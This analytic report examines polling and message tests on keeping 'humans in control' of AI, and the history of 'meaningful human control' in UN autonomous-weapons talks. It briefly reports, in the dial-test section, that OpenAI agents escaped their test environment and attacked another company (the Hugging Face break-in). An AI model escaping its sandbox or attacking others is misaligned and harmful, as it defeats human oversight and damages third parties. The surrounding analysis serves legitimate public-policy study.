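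The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, found even higher agreement when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reports that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. It also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it.

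These statements are also ambiguous. The off-switch question did not specify a mechanism, so one voter might have imagined cutting the power to a data centre and another a company withdrawing a faulty product. The statement about Congress contains two claims, so a voter who accepts only one cannot answer accurately.

People also want humans involved when the subject isn't catastrophe. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Even then, 81% wanted a combination of AI and a human, 14% only a human, and 3% only AI. The question was about control over a single decision, and the answers support the argument that "human control" expresses a value people can hold without believing any forecast about AI.

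### From 82% to 21%

In an AI Policy Institute survey, 82% of respondents opposed building smarter-than-human AI without proof of control. But when respondents to the same survey chose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban.

Other polls give figures in between. In an earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from September, offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

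| What people could choose | Survey | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% |
| Agree or disagree: no superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 69% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
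| Four options for the pace of development | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 30% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

If everyone in the AI Policy Institute survey answered both questions, at least 48% of voters surveyed gave answers at both ends of this table. They opposed building smarter-than-human AI without proof of control, but preferred standards to a ban.

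Their answers may have been consistent. The survey's ban would have covered every system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, which is much broader than a ban on AI smarter than humans. The standards included measures to stop AI from evading human control, so a voter could have seen them as the way for a company to show that its AI was controllable. Support for the Declaration's conditional ban is therefore probably higher than 21%. It is probably also lower than 82%, because the question that produced that figure mentioned no cost and no other policy.

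Voters' support for the ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was standards rather than no regulation. The AI Policy Institute also reports that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards. The wording of the ban was identical both times.

Critics of the broad message can argue that much of the support for a ban may disappear once lawmakers offer something milder, which they can nearly always do. But the milder option in this survey still dealt with catastrophe, since the standards covered bioweapons and AI that evades control. These polls did not make voters choose between a superintelligence ban and an everyday protection, such as having a person review a refused benefit or a doctor sign off on an insurer's decision. They therefore can't show whether people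 who want human control would settle for protections of that kind.

### Easy agreement

Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with almost any reasonable statement. Agreeing takes less effort than looking for objections, and disagreeing with "humans should be able to shut down powerful AI" would feel odd. A forced choice between two policies avoids this problem, but the result depends on which alternative is offered.

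ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows how much the form of a question can affect the answers. In March, ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked 2,200 adults about military AI. Of these, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and that AI alone should not make them. But only 57% rejected the idea of AI weapons ever deciding to take a life without a human making the final decision, and 29% accepted it.

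At least 4% of people accepted both, since 75% and 29% add up to 104%. They might have been thinking of exceptions, such as a ship under an attack too fast for its crew to handle. The general principle was 18 percentage points more popular than the rule that would enforce it without exceptions.

Sponsors can also influence the results, because they write the questions, choose the alternatives and decide which figures to headline. The Future of Life Institute took several of its statements almost word for word from a declaration it was about to promote. The AI Policy Institute intended most of its forced choices to pair each policy with the strongest objection to it, but its option for no regulation placed responsibility for illegal activity on users. An AI company's lobbyist would probably have cited new medicines or competition with China, arguments the institute mentions elsewhere in its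 report.

Polls without a campaign behind them show a similar pattern. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while only 9% were opposed. Max Roser of Our World in Data, a research publication, compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI and found that more people were negative than positive in every one (Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The positive share is smaller when pollsters offer a middle answer, because many people choose it, as 37% did in a recent Pew Research Center survey. Wording and sponsorship probably affect how large the majorities for human control are, but not whether they exist.

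The campaign polls are also less precise than the number of participants suggests. A random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, but the Future of Life Institute's question-by-question results, *AI Principles* (2026), give a margin of 4.7, about the same as for a random sample of 435. The margin is presumably wider because the institute weighted the answers by education, past vote and other characteristics, so some people counted for much more than others. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes similar weighting and a margin of 4.2. Both organisations used online panels, and margins of error don't cover possible differences between people who join such panels and people who don't.

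The wording also affects how far apart the parties look. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch, and the institute called partisan differences negligible. But in a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A Republican can want an off switch without worrying much about AI. That helps a campaign for control win support on the right, but some of those supporters may not care enough to keep pressing for it.

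### Control among sixteen worries

People can agree that humans should stay in control and still worry more about other AI risks. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research on decision-making, compared 16 concerns about AI. Its 403 American participants read a definition of each and rated their concern from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). *Study Report*, by Travis M., lists misinformation as the top concern, followed by scams and authoritarian control. People ceding more and more control to AI came seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth.

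The definition of ceding control was close to gradual disempowerment. It described AI taking over more functions of society and leaving people with less say over decisions and the future. The definition of superintelligence began with "the hypothetical scenario", which might have made superintelligence seem less pressing than the other concerns.

The difference of six places is weak evidence that people care more about ceding control than about superintelligence, because many of the averages were close together. Only the top three concerns scored clearly above most of the list, and only the suffering of AI systems, in last place, scored clearly below it. Every other concern, including superintelligence, averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

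Authoritarian control came third and the concentration of power fifth. Both are dangers of some people using AI to control others. Similarly, when Quinnipiac University asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The message "keep humans in control" addresses only the fear of autonomous agents.

Travis M. also found that participants who were more worried about one of the 16 concerns tended to be more worried about the others. In a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of patterns behind many answers, a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. This suggests that much of the difference between participants was in how worried they were about AI in general.

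This finding helps defenders of the broad message. If people who fear for their jobs are also more likely than average to fear superintelligence, a campaign that recruits worried workers will find more people open to its larger aim than it would in a random group. But the link between any two concerns was moderate. The average correlation was 0.48, so one concern typically accounts for only about 23% of the variation in another. Some of that correlation might also come from people who give high scores to everything.

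The correlation also doesn't show that raising one worry would raise another. To test whether concern about jobs increases concern about superintelligence, researchers have to vary what people hear about jobs and then measure how concerned they are about superintelligence.

In one small experiment, Clearer Thinking randomly chose about half of the participants to read a longer description of each concern, with examples, as well as the short definition. Their average concern was only 0.14 points higher on the scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explaining a danger at greater length doesn't seem to make people much more worried about it, at least when it is one of 16 they read about in a row.

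### How many people fear extinction

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. One argument for the broad phrase is that most people find talk of extinction too strange or frightening, but campaigners have less need for a vaguer phrase to introduce the subject if that worry is already so common.

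Other polls give much lower figures. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, compared with 84% concerned about its effect on misinformation. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

These figures come from different questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. YouGov asked about something that "will" happen, while Quinnipiac University asked about something that potentially could. The timing also matters, because Jain's survey ended in early June, before the Hugging Face break-in, and the September poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Fear of extinction may have grown over the summer, but the questions were worded too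 differently to tell by how much.

The high figure still weakens the case for avoiding the subject of human survival, because a canvasser who mentions it will meet many people who have already thought about it and are uneasy. The harder problem is that few of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as a top issue. A vaguer phrase might help if it connects AI to problems people already want to solve, but it would have to raise the priority of preventing a catastrophe, not only of protecting jobs.

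In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. A message about human control over everyday decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan, might narrow that gap because people can more easily imagine those decisions affecting them.

### Do present harms lead people to larger ones?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiment on whether one kind of worry crowds out another. The experiment tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from existing harms, which is the reverse of what critics of the broad message fear.

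Three online experiments between February and June 2024 included 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

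In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the difference was 0.25 points. These effects are modest, but they came from only five headlines.

Catastrophe headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a rise of 0.12 points, but this could have been due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

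One result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

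This is good evidence that people can worry about immediate harms and extinction at the same time. It counts against the view that campaigners must keep quiet about extinction to protect the people harmed by biased software. It doesn't directly show whether reading about biased software makes people more or less worried about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's public data could help answer that, because one group read only about immediate harms.

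Hoes and Gilardi also found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors in people's answers, whereas Clearer Thinking found a single dominant factor. These findings are compatible because Hoes and Gilardi asked mainly what AI might do, while Clearer Thinking asked how concerned people were. A person can dislike everything about AI and still think a deepfake is much more likely than a takeover.

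Crowding out could also happen where a survey of individuals would miss it. A person can easily hold two worries at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, argues that the experiments are evidence against the simple idea that individuals get distracted, but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

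### Messages that move people

Trippenbach and colleagues found that jobs and children were the themes most likely to mobilise people, and existential risk the least likely. They wrote and tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen times, each participant saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them sign a petition or contact a representative.

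This method prevents people from giving every message a high score. Existential risk did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of the six themes. But because the scores are relative, they can't show how many people would actually contact a representative, or whether the weakest message would still persuade more people than no message.

Trippenbach and colleagues say that a campaign about everyday harms could plausibly lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as mandatory safety testing, but that this won't happen automatically. They warn that the campaign could stall after a shallow win, such as age limits for chatbots. In their focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected this concern with political action and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

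Their work gives slight support for using the word "control". In focus groups, some of the professionals who worried most about AI and their jobs talked about it as part of a wider loss of control. People also described technological change as something that happens to them. These comments suggest that people may link their own jobs to society's future, but none of the six themes in the message test was about control. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, has endorsed the Declaration, so it has an interest in showing that broad campaigns succeed.

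In another experiment, a master's student at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI. One article was meant to frighten readers, another was meant to give them hope by describing efforts to reduce the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated existential risk 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of those who had read nothing. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no clear difference between them. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it.

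These results suggest that a campaign can talk directly about catastrophe and gain support for policies against it, without first discussing refused loans or chatbots. However, the study used only one article for each emotion, so other differences in the writing might explain the results. The student also admitted testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and did not include an article about everyday harms for comparison.

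*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message research firm Engagious, covers the tests that come closest to what campaigners do. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

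The researchers expected that they would need to build trust by talking about current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, before introducing catastrophic risk. In July, they tried to make that risk believable by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. This worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives.

Before the August round, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in became public. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked another company. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Conservatives who might have dismissed the danger as science fiction now found it plausible. According to Engagious, the new message had a "sizable persuasive effect", though its summary gives no figure.

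In the dial tests, the researchers did not randomly assign some conservatives to hear about the executives and others to hear about the break-in at the same time. They also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and openly acknowledging that the risks sound like Hollywood. Any of these changes, or a different mix of people, could have contributed to the result.

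Even so, the tests suggest that hearing about present harms isn't enough to convince everyone of catastrophic risk. In July, conservatives heard about the kinds of harm they already cared about and remained unconvinced of the larger danger. They seem to have needed a real example of a company losing control of its AI. Jain similarly argues that public opinion in general can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real.

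Participants in the July round also supported all six policies tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included a kill switch, government testing of AI systems, and a duty for companies to report worrying incidents. For policies like these, an alliance of people who support them for different reasons may be enough. But the six did not include a ban on superintelligence, which would require supporters to give up much more to avoid something that has not happened.

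### An experiment on the wording itself

None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear "keep humans in control" or a rival phrase. The British study of messages about billionaires came closest. One of its recordings ended with a call for human control but was mainly about catastrophic risk. FrameWorks tested explanations of how AI works. The polls measure whether people like the idea of human control, which was already clear.

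The missing experiment would randomly assign people to one of five groups. Four groups would read a short appeal by the same speaker, identical except for its slogan:

- "Keep humans in control of AI."
- "Make AI safe."
- "Stop AI from causing human extinction."
- "Everyone deserves a human decision."

The fifth group would read about an unrelated subject. Because the researchers would assign the slogans at random, they could conclude that the wording caused any difference too large to be luck.

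Participants would then explain in their own words what the campaign wanted to prevent. Two readers who didn't know which slogan each person had seen would sort the answers by whether humans would lose control of a decision, an AI system or society's future. They would also note whether participants named anyone as responsible. The results would be better evidence than the LessWrong dispute of what voters understand when a canvasser mentions losing control.

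Survey researchers could measure priorities by having each person divide 100 points among several aims, such as protecting jobs, protecting children, letting people appeal against automated decisions, and preventing superintelligence that nobody can control. Giving more points to one aim would leave fewer for the others, whereas people can agree with every item in a list of agree/disagree statements.

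The policy questions would need a similar trade-off, such as a choice between a right to have a person review any automated decision and a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is controllable. The researchers could also tell a random half of each group that Congress had already passed the right to a review, then ask everyone how strongly they supported the ban. If this news lowered support among people who had read "keep humans in control" but not among those who had read about extinction, the critics would have direct evidence that a small law can satisfy the broad demand. If support held up equally well in both groups, the critics' case would be much weaker.

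This would take more people than most polls include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 35% support for the ban, each group would need about 1,400 people, or 7,000 in total. Testing whether the news from Congress affected one group five points more than another would take roughly four times as many. With only 1,000 people split into five groups, even a simple difference between two groups would have to be about 13 points for the same chance of detecting it.

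Such an experiment would still not test the main advantage that defenders claim for the broad phrase, because participants have to read the appeal, while people in real life can scroll past it. Campaigners could test that advantage by showing each slogan in online advertisements to a different random group of 100,000 people and counting how many join. A month later, they could ask those who joined to write to their representatives in support of a superintelligence ban.

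With these results, the earlier recruitment calculation could use measured figures for how many more people the broad slogan attracts and what share of them will act in support of a ban. The Future of Life Institute could easily have included such a test in its advertising campaign.

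## How "meaningful human control" fared in the talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have been arguing since 2013 over "meaningful human control", a phrase similar to "keeping humans in control". Campaigners proposed it as a standard for autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person's intervention. The standard requires more than nominal human involvement, but governments have never agreed how much more. No other phrase about human control has such a long record in diplomacy. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* later used "meaningful human control" as the heading of one of its principles.

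### From a briefing paper to the United Nations

Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns to reduce the harm weapons do, proposed the phrase in April 2013 in response to the British government's policy on autonomous weapons. It asked for human control over each attack. The same month it helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which took up the idea. The campaign now has more than 300 member organisations, according to B.T.'s *FN-aftale om dræberrobotter skuffer organisationer* (2026).

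Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one government can block a decision. Many delegations spoke of meaningful human control at the early meetings but had no shared definition. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

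The exact phrase did less well in the group's own texts. In 2019 the experts agreed on 11 guiding principles that mention human responsibility and "human-machine interaction" but not meaningful human control. Later drafts called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegations were still debating what that meant in September 2025. A few weeks later, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) named human control as one of the main disagreements and said governments might well miss the UN Secretary-General's goal of a binding agreement by 2026.

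The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so supporters could make progress there without everyone's consent. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4 for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3 for a second, which called for consultations in New York. The United States supported both but voted against a third in November 2025. Like the statements from the AI summits, these resolutions placed no binding limits on anyone.

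### Twenty drones in a valley

In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained what "meaningful human control" should require. They started from two cases they expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a weapon uses force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals them to, without understanding what is going on.

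To avoid both, the people using a weapon need accurate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, including any civilians nearby. They need time to think about that information, and the authority and technical means to call off the attack. Someone must also be responsible for the result. These requirements apply to each attack, because a commander who approved a whole battle at once would know very little about whom the weapon might kill. The weapon must also be predictable.

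Roff and Moyes preferred "meaningful" to words such as "appropriate" partly because it was broad. The phrase was therefore a mild case of strategic ambiguity from the start, although they gave it much more content than a slogan usually has.

The United States had its own wording a few months before Article 36 did. A Pentagon directive of November 2012 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats later argued that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. They also argued that control differs from judgement, since an operator who approves every strike by reflex may have complete control of the weapon while exercising almost no judgement.

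Suppose a commander learns that enemy tanks are hidden somewhere in a valley of 100 square kilometres. Her intelligence officers tell her that the villagers have left. She checks that her drones can distinguish tanks from other vehicles and decides that the military gain justifies the small risk to civilians. She then sends 20 drones to search the valley for 12 hours and destroy any tank they find. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link. In the ninth hour, a family returns to its farmhouse, and a drone attacks a tank parked beside the house.

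The drones could satisfy the American wording, because a trained commander used her judgement before launching them. They would almost certainly fail Article 36's test. The commander is responsible for an attack whose time, place and target she did not know. She also did not know about the family, and had no chance to reconsider or call off the drone. She could have come much closer to meaningful control by sending the drones to one square kilometre for 20 minutes, with live video and a reliable way to stop them.

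*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, describes a way of separating judgement from control that Pakistan suggested in 2025. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has done what is feasible to reduce it. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack. Setting limits on the area, the duration and the type of target also counts as control, so the commander had some control at first.

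Even under Article 36's stricter phrase, her government could describe the whole 12-hour search as one attack and say that she had controlled it.

The American wording may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September. The source is *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of a Washington Post investigation.

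### What the experts deleted

The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted a final report by consensus. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough because governments agreed on elements of a possible future agreement. They also agreed to describe the weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

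Sari doubts the agreement is very deep. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final report covers components "operating together". The chair said the new wording meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. But Sari thinks it could include a sensor that only sometimes passes data to a weapon, and expects the question to come up again in any later negotiations.

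Hankyoreh 21 compared the report with the chair's draft from June and found that many safeguards had gone, including:

- a requirement that governments be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's behaviour well enough;
- a ban on using a weapon if nobody can foresee and limit the effects of an attack as the laws of war require;
- a rule against substantially changing a weapon's targets or mission limits without a person's action or approval;
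- a limit on how many attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.

The last of these could have applied directly to the drones in the valley.

Israel and the United States made legal arguments against the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. Israel said the laws of war require a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, not the ability to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States thought the ban repeated another rule. Austria replied that the ban had been in the text for a long time without anyone objecting.

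However, the experts had been working on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", according to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). A delegation could therefore go years without objecting to a passage and still demand its removal at the end.

On the final day, American and Russian diplomats also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), another summary of the Post's report. Tan adds that this happened in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

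The experts also argued about word order. The June draft called for "human judgement and control", but the final report refers to "control and human judgment". Portugal and Pakistan objected that "human" no longer describes "control" in the new order, so a machine might exercise the control. After the report was adopted without a vote, Türkiye said that these references "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war), according to a United Nations transcript. It added that they don't require constant direct human control throughout a weapon's use.

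Despite the cuts, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's 128 members had to decide in November whether to begin those negotiations. Midway through their Review Conference in Geneva, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted support from 98 governments (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's proposal shrank over the following days.

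| Stage | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Possibly "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled many delegates |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
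| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia refused to accept the words "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference ended at 4:45 a.m. on 21 November with an agreement to spend the next two years drafting an instrument, but did not settle whether it would be binding. According to B.T., the chair told the news agency AFP that the process would clarify which weapons governments could ban and which they could regulate. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

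In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark called the result of the talks "an empty agreement" and urged governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard".

### What the phrase achieved

Supporters of control language can point out that a phrase from a small organisation helped set the agenda for governments. People who disagreed about whether to ban or regulate autonomous weapons could still discuss how much control a person should keep. Support for a treaty has also grown, from 42 countries that said in September 2025 they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

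It isn't clear how much of this growth the phrase caused. During the same years, armies tested or used such weapons in Ukraine, which gave governments a more urgent reason to act.

The record also supports the opposite reading, that the phrase let governments agree without accepting limits. Türkiye is the clearest example. It joined the consensus on "control and human judgment" but denied that the words added any legal duty and said the work should not lead to a binding agreement. After more than 12 years of talks, no treaty requires meaningful human control over an attack.

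But Russia understood the proposal to negotiate prohibitions when it rejected it in November, so ambiguity can't explain that result. Russia would have vetoed a clearer phrase too. The September session suggests that clarity could even be a disadvantage under consensus rules. Delegations deleted precise safeguards, such as the limit on the number of attacks, and kept a vague phrase that each government could interpret for itself, partly because it required so little of them.

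Two earlier bans show that campaigners have alternatives to broad language. In 1995 the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Some governments also sought a total ban on anti-personnel landmines under the convention. When that failed, they agreed on a ban outside it in 1997, only five years after the international campaign began. The United States, Russia and China did not join the landmine ban.

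Each treaty banned a particular weapon. Autonomy is harder to ban because it is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, sometimes with a software update. Landmines also had many visible victims before the campaign started. These precedents therefore only modestly support the idea that a narrower demand would have worked better for autonomous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants a treaty to include a narrower rule. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on the ICRC's law blog, also calls for a ban on anti-personnel systems. Under such a rule, a drone designed to hunt soldiers would be illegal no matter how carefully a commander had set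 its limits. Governments could still argue about whether a drone that attacks a tank is targeting the crew.

### A demand to stop supplying the technology

Some campaigners now want to keep AI out of military targeting altogether. In June 2026 Amnesty International published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, by organisations and individuals. It asks companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It also asks governments to stop using AI in targeting.

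The statement is mainly about software that recommends targets to people. If a person approves each strike, such software would probably fall outside the experts' description of an autonomous weapon, which requires that no human intervene. The signatories think such approval can be almost worthless. They cite reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours, with AI helping to generate targets. That is about one every 86 seconds. This pace explains why the signatories fear that approval has become a rubber stamp, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many officers could have been reviewing targets at once.

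They explicitly reject a "human in the loop" as a solution and say that meaningful human control is not possible with the technology in its current form. They ask governments for an unconditional end to exports of AI that targets people. But they still make meaningful human control a condition for exporting AI for other kinds of military decision-making, along with accountability, oversight and transparency.

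These campaigners seem to be criticising nominal control as too weak, not the standard that Article 36 proposed. Roff and Moyes had already objected to having a person press a button because a computer signals them to. The signatories also judge that armies can't currently meet the stricter standard, so they ask for a halt in the meantime. Their demand is also easier to check in one respect, because an outsider can more easily find out whether a company has a contract than whether an officer thought carefully about a target.

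Others still campaign for human control. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September session, Bonnie Docherty praised the draft for combining bans with rules on use and for stressing the role people should play in the use of force. In his November statement, Tegmark asked for binding rules without mentioning human control, but the statement was only a few paragraphs long, so we can conclude little from the omission.

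### How far the comparison carries

In the weapons talks, one government could block what a large majority wanted. Campaigners for AI laws rarely face that obstacle at home. A legislature can pass a law by majority, voters can replace lawmakers who oppose it, and courts can enforce it. California did not need every insurer's consent to adopt its rule that only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

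The audiences also differ. Diplomats read drafts with lawyers and know that other governments may interpret a phrase differently. A voter who hears "keep humans in control" from a canvasser may not notice that it has more than one meaning. The weapons talks therefore provide little evidence about whether the phrase can win over the public, or whether people who join for one reason later support a stronger demand.

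The Geneva talks are more informative about what happens when governments turn agreed words into rules. Opponents there could accept a general reference to control and still fight each specific duty. An AI company could likewise welcome human control while lobbying a national parliament against outside reviews or limits on training. It would have no veto, but it could persuade lawmakers to weaken a bill.

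The comparison is closest for campaigns that want an international agreement, such as Humans in Control and Team Human. In September 2026 heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and the Future of Life Institute responded by asking for immediate limits on AI that improves itself. Any agreement on superintelligence would need at least the United States and China, and the weapons talks give little reason to expect that endorsing human control will lead a government to accept strict rules. But the two countries could negotiate directly, without waiting for a consensus of 128 governments.
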